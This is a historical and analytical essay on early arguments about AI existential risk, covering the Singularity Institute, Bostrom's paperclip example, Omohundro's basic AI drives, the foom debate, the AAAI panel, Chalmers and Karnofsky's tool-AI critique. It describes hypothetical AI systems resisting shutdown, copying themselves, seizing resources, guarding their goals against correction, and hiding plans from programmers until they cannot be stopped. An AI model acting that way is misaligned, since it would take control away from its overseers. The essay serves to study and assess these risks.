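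This only partly answers the argument about rivals. If the careless teams will finish anyway, the world has a 1 per cent chance instead of 10 when the careful team withdraws. Stopping helps only if the team uses the time to improve its odds before the others finish, or if someone persuades the others to stop too. Several readers raised this in the comments, including Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. The frontier labs would later face the same choice with far more money involved.

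Around May 2004 Yudkowsky wrote "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", first called "Collective Volition", which gave a new answer to the question of what a Friendly AI should aim at. He treated the paper as provisional, and joked in it that it should not become "dreadfully obsolete until late June". Roughly, he proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and should act where those wishes agree. Neither a programmer's own moral opinions nor those common in 2004 would then have special authority. The obvious difficulty is that people's wishes might still not agree after this improvement, or might agree on something dreadful.

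Yudkowsky never wanted programmers to write down the content of morality. In each of his proposals the machine would work out most of it, so the proposals have more in common than the story of a reversal suggests. They differ in how the machine would do this. At first he expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to discover what was right. In 2001 he wanted designers to build an AI that understood human judgements and was sensitive to its programmers' intentions. By 2004 he wanted an AI to draw on the considered wishes of humanity as a whole, which it would do only if somebody had designed it to.

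### How well the story fits the record

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* was written about six years after the event it describes, by someone who was teaching readers how to reason. It tells a conversion story, with a single moment when "everything fell into place at once". Documents from the time suggest a slower change.

A reader who commented on the essay quoted a post that Yudkowsky had written on 9 December 2002, and asked whether it came before or after the realisation. In the post, Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence and would gladly share his ideas if somebody provided at least $100 million a year. But nobody was paying enough attention to support such work, he wrote, and "Moore's Law goes on ticking", a reference to the steady growth in computing power. He gave these as the reasons for having an institute for artificial intelligence.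 He was open to another route, but he still felt that time was short and that AI was the practical choice.

The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, which fits a decision to stop preparing to write code. But in April that year, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed bright programmers and an executive director, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talent. When Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, the institute announced that he would cultivate a community with "the necessary resources to develop Friendly AI". The institute, now called MIRI, describes the recognition of the alignment problem as taking place from 2000 to 2003.

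These documents are consistent with the essay, since Yudkowsky could have changed his mind quickly even if the organisation took years to follow. But they show that "stop" meant only that he no longer tried to build an AI soon. He began trying to learn how to build one safely, and still intended to build it later.

The institute's official statements of purpose, which Timelines Wiki reproduces, show how long that aim lasted.

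| From | Stated purpose | Role of building |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | The whole purpose |
| 2007 | "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | Still the purpose, with safety spelled out |
| 2010 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", support a research community, and improve humanity's chance of surviving future technology | Theory comes first |
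| 2013 | Ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact" | Last of four tasks, to undertake "as necessary" |

Humanity's survival first appears in these statements in 2010, eight years after the realisation. The 2013 statement, from the year the institute became MIRI, still allows that the institute might "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals".

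The institute's activities partly matched its statement of purpose. In July 2008 it helped to found OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI led by Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research. OpenCog also received money from a Google programme, which paid for 11 interns that summer. Goertzel did not share Yudkowsky's view of the danger, and in October 2010 he published an essay called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)".

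Yudkowsky hadn't given up on building Friendly AI either. In February 2011 the institute's staff spoke to GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky later criticised the institute publicly. According to notes hosted by Open Philanthropy (2011), Yudkowsky would attend a conference on AGI at Google, hoping to make the connections he needed to build a Friendly AI team "down the line".

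By 2005 the institute had begun trying to persuade other people of the risks of AI, while still planning to build AGI itself. In February of that year it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and during the year it gave presentations on AI and existential risk at Stanford University and elsewhere. Yudkowsky also wrote chapters for an academic book on global catastrophes. The institute gave up building AGI in favor of warning about it only much later. Now called MIRI, it calls for everyone to stop all AI development until somebody has solved the alignment problem.

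### What the turn cost and what it offered

Defenders of the historical reply can draw encouragement from this history, because Yudkowsky's warning worked against his own project. In January 2000 he was already arguing for the project on the grounds that AI would save the world from nanotechnology. Adding that AI itself could kill everyone made the project slower, harder and less attractive to the programmers and investors he had hoped to recruit. In 2008 he wrote that AGI researchers respect either working programs or a start-up that will write some once it has funding, and that saying "I'm not ready to write code" destroys a person's status among them. Someone who wanted only to promote his AI would have had little reason to say it.

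But the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds. One sceptical commenter on the essay ridiculed the idea that only heroic self-restraint kept Yudkowsky and his colleagues from writing dangerous code, and pointed out that a position which "never produces anything that one can evaluate" is safe from failure. The objection is fair, because nothing suggests that the institute could have built a superintelligence in 2002. It gave up only a plan, and calling that plan too dangerous did less damage to its author's reputation than calling it hopeless would have.

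Yudkowsky kept his income after the institute changed course. Its tax filings record grants to him for AI research from 2002 to 2005 and a salary after that, according to Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (Reinhart, 2011). The sums were small at first, and the institute had a balance of about $32,000 at the end of 2004. Public support grew sharply in 2006, after the institute had begun to speak about existential risk to wider audiences. Warnings may have raised more money than plans to build AI, but by then the institute had also hired a director with a background in nonprofit management, moved close to Silicon Valley and found larger donors, so the timing cannot show which of these changes caused the growth.

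The Singularity Institute, the first AI risk nonprofit, wanted to build AI itself. From 2001 it warned that a badly designed superintelligence could be a catastrophe and said it intended to design a good one. The more seriously donors took the danger, the more reason they had to fund the institute's own AI. Safety-minded labs have since made a similar case to investors. Some of the early warnings therefore came from people with an AI project of their own, although the institute was a charity with no product on sale and no shareholders, and it was making this argument nine years before DeepMind existed.

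One part of the capture charge has no support in these years. A company that exaggerates a danger to capture its regulators must want regulation, and the Singularity Institute did not. In 2000 Yudkowsky planned to resist or evade regulation, and in 2001 he marked it with a minus sign. Even a later institute paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the benefits of AI, and the competitive advantages it would bring, would make a restrictive global treaty very difficult to enforce, and gave this as a reason to promote the development of Friendly AI instead.

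## The core arguments on paper, 2002 to 2008

By 2001 concern about AI risk had a nonprofit behind it, but anyone who wanted to criticise the argument had to dig it out of the hundreds of pages of *Creating Friendly AI*. Over the next seven years, three authors set out parts of it in four shorter texts. Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at Yale and then Oxford, Stephen Omohundro was a computer scientist with his own AI company, and Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute. None of them wrote the whole case as a chain of premises, but their texts combine into one:

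1. AI systems can become far more capable than people.
2. How capable a system is does not determine what its goals are.
3. Most goals give a capable system reasons to gather resources and to resist shutdown.
4. It is hard to specify a goal that stays good for people when a very powerful system pursues it.
5. People may lose control of the system before they find and correct a mistake in its goal.

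If all five hold, builders who mean well could still cause human extinction.

### A name for the stakes

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He classed a car theft as personal and endurable, and a genocide as local and terminal. He called dangers that are both global and terminal *existential risks*, and complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about them. Societies have learned to handle fires, epidemics and wars by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an existential disaster and do better next time.

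AI had a modest place in the paper. Bostrom listed eleven possible causes of sudden extinction, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, just behind the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that gets shut down. He gave superintelligence one short paragraph there, though he also listed a flawed superintelligence among the ways that humanity might survive in some form but lose most of its potential. His subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent. He gave no separate figure for AI.

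### Capability without human motives

The first premise came mostly from Good. Omohundro quoted Good's sentence about the "last invention" in two talks in 2007, both times without the proviso that the machine be docile. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom added that software is easy to copy, so one artificial mind could become many at almost no cost beyond the hardware.

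For the second premise, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible" and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. He used the example to show that an artificial mind could have almost any goal. This seems to be its first appearance in an academic paper. Just before this example, he wrote that a superintelligence might equally well have serving humanity as its highest goal, with no wish to rebel. He accepted that a superintelligence could surpass people at moral reasoning, if ethics is something that reasoning can discover, but he still thought its designers would have to choose its original motivations.

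Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", explains why people find this difficult to accept. People predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains are built alike, but fails with other kinds of minds. Yudkowsky's example was the old science fiction magazine cover on which an alien monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist assumed that a creature with a separate evolutionary history would find her attractive. The fear that an intelligent machine will resent its masters, which Yudkowsky had already dismissed in *Creating Friendly AI*, rests on the same mistake.

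Bostrom had already dismissed the kind of AI danger shown in films. In a footnote to the 2002 paper, he wrote that robots of roughly human ability were extremely unlikely to exterminate humanity in a conventional war. He also warned that people overestimate dangers that make good stories.

Yudkowsky's chapter also contains a warning for alarmists. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that doesn't mean it will, because it would also need a reason to. By the same logic, showing that a superintelligence could kill everyone does not show that it would. The second premise establishes only that a powerful machine might have a strange goal, and most strange goals do not involve a wish to harm anyone.

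### Why a chess robot would resist shutdown

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) supplied the reason for conflict that was missing from the warnings of Turing, Wiener and Good. In his conference talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro started with a robot whose only goal was the apparently harmless one of playing chess. He predicted that, without very careful design, a powerful robot of this kind would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

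His reasoning uses the economist's model of a rational agent. The agent gives each possible outcome *o* a number *U(o)*, its utility, which measures how well that outcome serves the agent's goal. It then chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

To evaluate an action, the robot multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that action, then adds up the results. Suppose the robot scores one point for each game it plays and expects to play 1,000 more, but its owner reaches for the off switch. If the robot lets the owner turn it off, it scores 0. If it spends ten games' worth of time disabling the switch, it scores 990. Disabling the switch is therefore the better action for the robot, even though nobody has given it a fear of death. If a second computer would let it play another 500 games, taking one scores higher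 still, unless the robot's goal accounts for the loss to the computer's owner.

The robot would protect its goal for the same reason. If someone reprogrammed it to play checkers, it would stop playing chess, which is as bad as being destroyed when judged by its present goal. Bostrom had used the same reasoning in 2003 to reassure people. He argued that a superintelligence that starts out friendly can be relied on not to get rid of its friendliness deliberately, just as a true friend would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. Together, the two arguments imply that a great deal depends on the first goal the builders install.

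Omohundro knew that many AI programs did not work like the economist's agent, but he expected self-improvement to make them more like it. In his *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he imagined someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. A theorem in economics shows that any agent that does not act as if it maximizes expected utility is open to such losses. A machine that could inspect and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove these weaknesses, whatever design it started from.

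But the theorem requires only that an agent's preferences be consistent, whatever they are. A machine that values stopping when its owner tells it to, above everything else, can satisfy the theorem as well as the chess robot does. The robot's resistance to shutdown therefore comes from its simple, open-ended goal and its ability to make plans about its own switch. An ordinary chess program cannot make such plans, because it considers only moves on the board. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objected that Omohundro's argument would make people afraid of simple chess algorithms. Omohundro had limited his claim to systems that become "sufficiently powerful", without saying how powerful that is.

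Omohundro defined his "drives" as tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted", and suggested giving systems goals with built-in limits on resource use. But he doubted that designers could prohibit unwanted behaviours one by one. If they forbade a system to alter its own code, for example, it might build a second system to do the forbidden work. He argued, plausibly but without proof, that the drives follow from almost any goal because energy, matter, space and time are useful for most purposes.

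Omohundro had expected audiences to accept the problem and start working on safe designs. Instead, some listeners stood up "red in the face" to object, as he recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

### Getting the goal right

Wiener had shown that people can state a purpose badly. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom described a more specific mistake, where designers give a machine a subgoal as if it were the final goal. In his example, a machine turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. The example closely resembles the Riemann hypothesis story in *Creating Friendly AI*, and Bostrom cited an earlier version of that document.

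In his chapter, Yudkowsky distinguishes philosophical failure from technical failure. In a philosophical failure, the builders give the machine the goal they chose, but it was a bad goal. In a technical failure, they choose a good goal but the machine ends up with a different one. He illustrates technical failure with a story about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise cloudy weather. The story may be a legend, but real machine learning systems can fail this way because several different rules can fit the same examples. Wiener's problem therefore extends to machines whose purpose nobody writes down. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a machine that learned about human happiness from pictures of smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling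 faces.

Bostrom suggested a partial solution in 2003. The designers could ask the superintelligence to work out what they would have wanted if they had thought about the matter for a very long time. They would not have to define a good outcome in detail, but would still have to build a machine that acts on the answer.

No existing system was capable enough to test this fourth premise, so the evidence for it consisted of thought experiments and anecdotes. These showed that a goal can go wrong in ways its designers did not foresee, but left open whether avoiding this would take ordinary care or decades of research.

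### Losing control before the mistake shows

The fifth premise is a reply to the possible objection that people will fix AI's faults as they do those of every new technology. Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take "a matter of days rather than years", which would leave little time to notice a mistake. He also doubted that confinement would work, and cited Yudkowsky's games with human gatekeepers as "preliminary experimental evidence" that a machine could talk its way out.

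Yudkowsky compared a sudden rise in machine intelligence with the first nuclear reactor. A chain reaction dies out if each fission causes, on average, slightly less than one further fission, but grows if it causes slightly more than one. An AI that improves itself might likewise pass a threshold and then advance very quickly. The analogy explains how a small change could have a huge effect, but it is not evidence that AI research has such a threshold, so it does not fill the gap in Good's argument.

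In Bostrom's paperclip example, well-meaning programmers mistakenly give a machine the top goal of making paperclips. It becomes far more capable than they are (premise 1). It may understand that they would hate the result, but this doesn't change its goal (premise 2). It can make more paperclips with more metal and energy and no interference, so it has a reason to hide its plans until the programmers can no longer stop it (premise 3). The programmers miss the error because the goal seems reasonable while the machine is weak (premise 4), and by the time they see the problem, the machine is too powerful to correct (premise 5). It then turns the Earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories. Human bodies are also raw material, since "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else", as Yudkowsky wrote in his chapter.

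The story fails if any one of its premises is false. If the machine gains ability slowly, for example, the programmers may catch it when it first steals metal and correct its goal. A machine that aimed to make a thousand paperclips and then shut down would have much less reason to take over the planet, although it might still put a lot of effort into checking the count.

The fifth premise was the weakest in 2008. It assumed that capability would grow rapidly and that a machine with a bad goal would give no useful warning while it was still weak. The support for rapid growth was an analogy and some plausible reasoning. The second premise was the strongest because it claimed only that intelligence and a strange goal can go together. One weak premise matters because the argument needs all five. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give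 the whole argument about a 33 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, the chance is about 3 per cent.

### Journals, employers and a shared circle

The 2002 paper has the clearest record of academic review. Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when the paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and Oxford's research repository lists it as peer reviewed. The journal was originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*, after the movement to enhance human beings with technology. Its referees were probably more willing to take superintelligence seriously than referees at a mainstream philosophy journal would have been.

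By 2003 Bostrom worked in Oxford's philosophy faculty. His six-page paperclip paper appeared in a volume from an institute for systems research and cybernetics, which was not a prominent place to publish. It reached more philosophers when Susan Schneider included it in her 2009 anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy*. Omohundro's paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on AGI, co-edited by Ben Goertzel of the Singularity Institute. Oxford University Press published Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković.

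The authors read and promoted each other's work, so their agreement about the danger adds less support than the same conclusion from four unconnected researchers would. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom thanked Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, and acknowledged discussions with Bill Joy. Omohundro sat on the institute's advisory board, as his notice *The Singularity Summit 2007* records.

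Omohundro was developing AI at his own company when he warned about its dangers, which counts against the claim that the early authors had no AI to sell. He had been a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois, according to Edge's *Steve Omohundro*, but by 2007 he was president of Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto. He told the Singularity Summit that his company was working on AI that could understand and improve itself. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he argued that people are so bad at programming that machines should write software instead, and his company was developing that kind of technology. He then warned that such machines would be dangerous unless their builders gave them human values. He knew of at least five groups working on self-improving systems, including his own.

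Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would have the dangerous tendencies. That would have included his own company's AI, so the warning gave customers a reason to be wary of it. He also told the Stanford audience that no such system existed yet, and at the summit he declined to discuss the details of his own. These facts weigh against reading his warning as an early version of the frontier labs' pitch that AI is powerful and dangerous and a responsible company should build it.

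Bostrom wanted someone to build superintelligence, though he had no company of his own. He argued in 2002 that it should come early because it could reduce other risks, especially from nanotechnology. His 2003 paper, which contains the paperclip example, concludes that the safest course is to create superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that people would probably have to face its dangers eventually, and that if nanotechnology came first they would have to survive the dangers of both. In 2000, Yudkowsky had given much the same reason for hurrying. The academic argument about AI risk therefore began alongside an argument for building AI quickly, several years before any frontier lab could profit from either.

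### The Future of Humanity Institute

In November 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University and became its director. It belonged to the philosophy faculty and to a new interdisciplinary school funded by James Martin, a wealthy author and computing consultant. People could now study existential risk as a university job, with colleagues working on the same subject and Oxford's name on their papers.

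The institute's early research went beyond AI to include the ethics of human enhancement, the biases that distort people's judgement about the future, and many kinds of catastrophe. *Global Catastrophic Risks* reflects this range, with chapters on asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war alongside Yudkowsky's on AI. Readers who would never have visited the Singularity Institute's website could find his argument in an academic book, next to dangers they already took seriously. Bostrom stayed at the institute, where he developed the argument into his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

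## Academic and outside scrutiny, 2008 to 2013

Before 2008, most people who had studied the arguments closely were friends or colleagues of the people who made them. Over the next five years, an economist, a panel of AI researchers, a prominent philosopher and a charity evaluator each examined parts of the case. The philosopher broadly accepted the part he examined, and the others mostly did not.

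### Could one project pull far ahead?

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, the economist who had challenged Vinge ten years earlier, debated Yudkowsky in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*.

Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI might improve itself so fast that it far surpassed the rest of the world. Hanson expected gradual progress across many groups, with no dramatic advantage for whoever came first. A project three months ahead of its nearest rival would have a system about 9 per cent more capable if capability doubled every two years, but about 8,000 times more capable if it doubled every week. Rivals can also close a gap by copying, so the dispute was partly about how easily improvements spread.

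The answer affects the fifth premise of the case for extinction, that people may lose control before they can correct a mistake. If Hanson was right, people would encounter many weak and faulty AIs before a strong one, and no single faulty system could overpower all the others.

Hanson reasoned from economic history. In his *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, Awret (2012) summarises Hanson's view that long-run growth trends are a better guide than Good's argument about machines designing machines, and that what matters is the ability of whole societies rather than of single minds. Yudkowsky thought that several separate lines of reasoning led to foom. In 2010 he advised a doubter to imagine one future in which AIs improve explosively and one in which they don't, and to ask which made more sense. Because this kind of machine has never existed, both growth trends and people's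 sense of what is plausible are weak evidence about it.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky gave way. Dai and Crowley write in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* that the two argued in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and that Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. An economist writing for Econlib sided with Hanson but was surprised that he found superintelligence plausible at all. Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky was therefore narrower than the one most academics would have had with either of them.

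### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI. In 2008 he convened an AAAI panel on the long-term future of the field. He told The New York Times for *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that computer scientists would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later, because people who were very concerned about intelligent machines were becoming more vocal.

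AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. The others included Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun and Andrew Ng, all leading researchers in machine learning or robotics. Nobody on the list came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. Nineteen members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

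*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about large-scale loss of control. The group studying these questions suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman, the panel's co-chairs, did not give that explanation themselves, and came closest when they remarked that AI had progressed gracefully, at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing. Slow progress by human researchers is a reason to expect human-level AI to arrive late, but it doesn't show what would happen once machines could do the research.

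The panel recommended research into understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". But the panel was more worried about nearer problems, such as criminals using machine learning to build malicious software, or machines that simulate emotions. Mitchell told The New York Times that the meeting had changed his thinking, and that he now wanted to speak out about the vast amount of data that companies and others collect on people's lives.

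At least one panel member, David McAllester, did not share the general scepticism. He chaired the group on the pace and control of AI, which had reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity* (2009), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted a conversation in which McAllester predicted an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer would repeatedly improve itself. McAllester thought computers might surpass human thinking within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. Horvitz and Selman did not say how many members agreed with him.

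They described their report as interim, but AAAI's page on the study offers no final one. In later slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no urgent need to act. The warnings came from outside AI, and members felt they were alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". The panel's verdict is good evidence of what prominent AI researchers believed in 2009, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind it.

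### Chalmers and his critics

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, put the intelligence explosion in a form that critics could attack one premise at a time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued as follows:

1. There will be AI of at least human level.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.
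4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence.

He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. For all three steps, he assumed that no disaster would intervene and that nobody would decide to stop.

For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it. He also argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. For the second, he pointed out that engineers can usually improve their programs. By contrast, human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but gives parents no obvious way to make their next child a genius.

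The third premise depends on an assumption that Good had left out in 1965, which Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He accepted that the thesis would fail if each improvement made the next one smaller, and thought this perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind. His main reply was that a fairly small difference in design ability separated Turing from an average person, yet Turing invented the computer and an average person invents nothing of importance. This is thin evidence for a general law, since it is a single case and Turing built on other people's mathematics.

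Chalmers thought that if anything prevented superintelligence, it would most likely be a decision not to build it. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not stop AI development, because stopping would make a foreign power more likely to reach superintelligence first. By 1998, Good had also come to fear such competition between countries.

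Chalmers's *The singularity* (2010) was only partly independent of the Singularity Institute. The Australian National University lists the article as peer reviewed, and Chalmers was not an employee of the institute. But an invitation to the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit had prompted him to develop his ideas, and he referred readers to the institute's *Creating Friendly AI* for a much fuller treatment of how to give an AI good values.

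The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* followed the paper with a symposium of 26 invited and submitted replies. In his response, *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about four authors who thought a singularity likely, eleven who were sympathetic, three mild sceptics and seven complete sceptics. Only three of the complete sceptics engaged with his arguments in detail.

One of them, the Yale AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of improvements, each much smaller than the last, approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already ruled this out, because a new system counted as a step only if it improved on the last by at least a fixed amount. This reply keeps the argument logically valid but doesn't show that real machines could keep taking steps of that size. McDermott also thought that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war deserved more attention than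 a singularity. Chalmers answered that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it.

Eight of the contributors were AI researchers, and by Chalmers's count six of them were sympathetic or convinced. None of the eight had served on the AAAI panel, which had leaned toward skepticism. AAAI had picked prominent members of the field, while the journal had attracted people with something to say about the singularity. Together the two exercises involved about 33 AI researchers, but neither was a survey, so they cannot show what the field as a whole thought.

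Both also focused on whether superintelligence would arrive. Only three of the 26 replies were mainly about how to handle it. In one of them, Ben Goertzel, formerly of the Singularity Institute, proposed an "AI Nanny", a slightly superhuman machine with surveillance powers that would delay the singularity until people understood how to make it go well.

Goertzel thought that advanced AI could be dangerous, but in his October 2010 essay against the institute's "Scary Idea", he rejected the stronger claim that anyone who built AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He complained that nobody had published a rigorous argument for it. Goertzel was trying to build AGI himself, so he had an interest in rejecting the claim, but readers with no such project made the same complaint. *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010), a post on Yudkowsky's discussion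 site LessWrong, objected that people were donating large sums to the institute although there was "no peer review" of its ideas. Yudkowsky answered that scientists had no reason to review such long arguments because they would gain no prestige from working through them.

In 2012, Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, an academic collection that printed critical responses to many of its chapters. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote a chapter making the institute's case for an intelligence explosion. The editors also reprinted the AAAI panel's findings, as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), with a response arguing that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons. But academics had still given little attention to the premises about an AI's goals.

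### Karnofsky on tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote the most thorough criticism of those premises. Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute. In May 2012, Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong.

Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute had built an AGI and had a formal argument, checked by 100 of the world's best-qualified people, that the AGI's goals were Friendly. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent if anyone switched it on. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where experts prove that a system is secure and later discover that the proof was wrong or that they had defined security wrongly. Cryptographers can learn from such failures, but the institute would be risking the world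 on an untested theory.

This objection strengthens the fourth premise, that it is hard to specify a goal that stays good for people. Karnofsky agreed that a powerful AI acting on its own would probably be disastrous, but he did not think better theory could make it safe.

Karnofsky's alternative was to build a different kind of machine, which he called a *tool*. Google Maps, for example, compares possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Tools and agents both calculate which action would score highest, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool only reports it. Omohundro's chess robot disables its off switch because it is an agent. As a tool, it would report that disabling the switch leads to more chess, and its owner could read this and turn it off.

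Karnofsky had found a real gap in Omohundro's argument, which defined an AI as a system that tries to accomplish goals by acting in the world. Anyone who thinks AGI could be a tool can accept Omohundro's reasoning about shutdown and still deny that it applies to such a system.

Karnofsky also answered three replies that he had heard in conversation:

| Reply | Karnofsky's answer |
|---|---|
| An AI that improves itself must become an agent | It could run for a set number of rounds and produce another tool |
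| A tool must gather data, which is already a kind of action | It could work from fixed data and recommend what people should collect next |
| People will build agents anyway, to beat their rivals | Anyone that reckless would ignore Friendliness theory too, so the remedy is security |

Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier essay that even a machine which only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague. In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky raised the more practical difficulty that a very capable tool might propose a plan with far more consequences than anyone could check. To warn people about the consequences they would mind, it would have to know what they care about, which brings back much of the original problem.

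Yudkowsky's reply shows that tools are not automatically safe, though a machine that waits for permission still gives people a chance to catch mistakes. The greater weakness in Karnofsky's proposal is that people want agents. In 2010, Chalmers thought that AI without goals of its own might pose fewer risks, but he expected someone to build autonomous systems eventually. AI companies have since done so because customers will pay for a system that finishes a job without needing their approval at every step.

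Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute's scenario required many specific things to happen. He described another scenario in which specialised tools transform the world before AGI arrives and make earlier theory useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He estimated a more than 90 per cent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

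### Doubts about the institute itself

Karnofsky was just as critical of the organisation. He thought that if its arguments were good, it should have won more impressive endorsements by then. Supporters pointed him to Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, but he found no statement by either man endorsing the institute's specific views. He also thought that the staff had published little for their number, and that their achievements did not support their belief in their own superior rationality. In 2009 the institute had also lost $118,803 to theft, 22 per cent of that year's budget of $541,080.

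Some donors told Karnofsky the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a gift. He rejected this reasoning and noted that Yudkowsky did too. Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving it.

Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, read a draft and wrote that he generally agreed the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or mistaken but not yet answered in clear writing. He put the objection about tools in the second group. Karnofsky counted this candour in the institute's favour.

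Karnofsky also conceded that reducing existential risk was a promising cause for donors. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if the only open questions had been when AGI would arrive, how powerful it would be and whether it would attack people.

He later changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and said so publicly in 2016. By then he was leading Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell. He made AI risk one of its priorities, and it gave money to MIRI the same year. His reversal shows that a well-informed critic with no stake in the case for AI risk could come to accept it. But he had talked at length with many of MIRI's supporters, so it is hard to tell how much the arguments changed his mind and how much his social ties did.

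### Industry's part in the scrutiny

In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the internet telephone company Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University. It studies AI alongside other dangers such as engineered diseases. Price and Rees were already well known for their work in other subjects, which made the topic more respectable. Tallinn already supported the Singularity Institute and had debated the idea of tool AI with Karnofsky in 2011.

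Industry was involved in concern about AI risk by 2008, when Horvitz convened the AAAI panel while working for Microsoft. The programme for the panel's public briefing in July 2009, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists him under Microsoft Research. People who give the historical reply sometimes say that the concern arose before industry was involved, but the panel makes this false by 2008. Tallinn's role is a weaker reason to doubt it by 2012.

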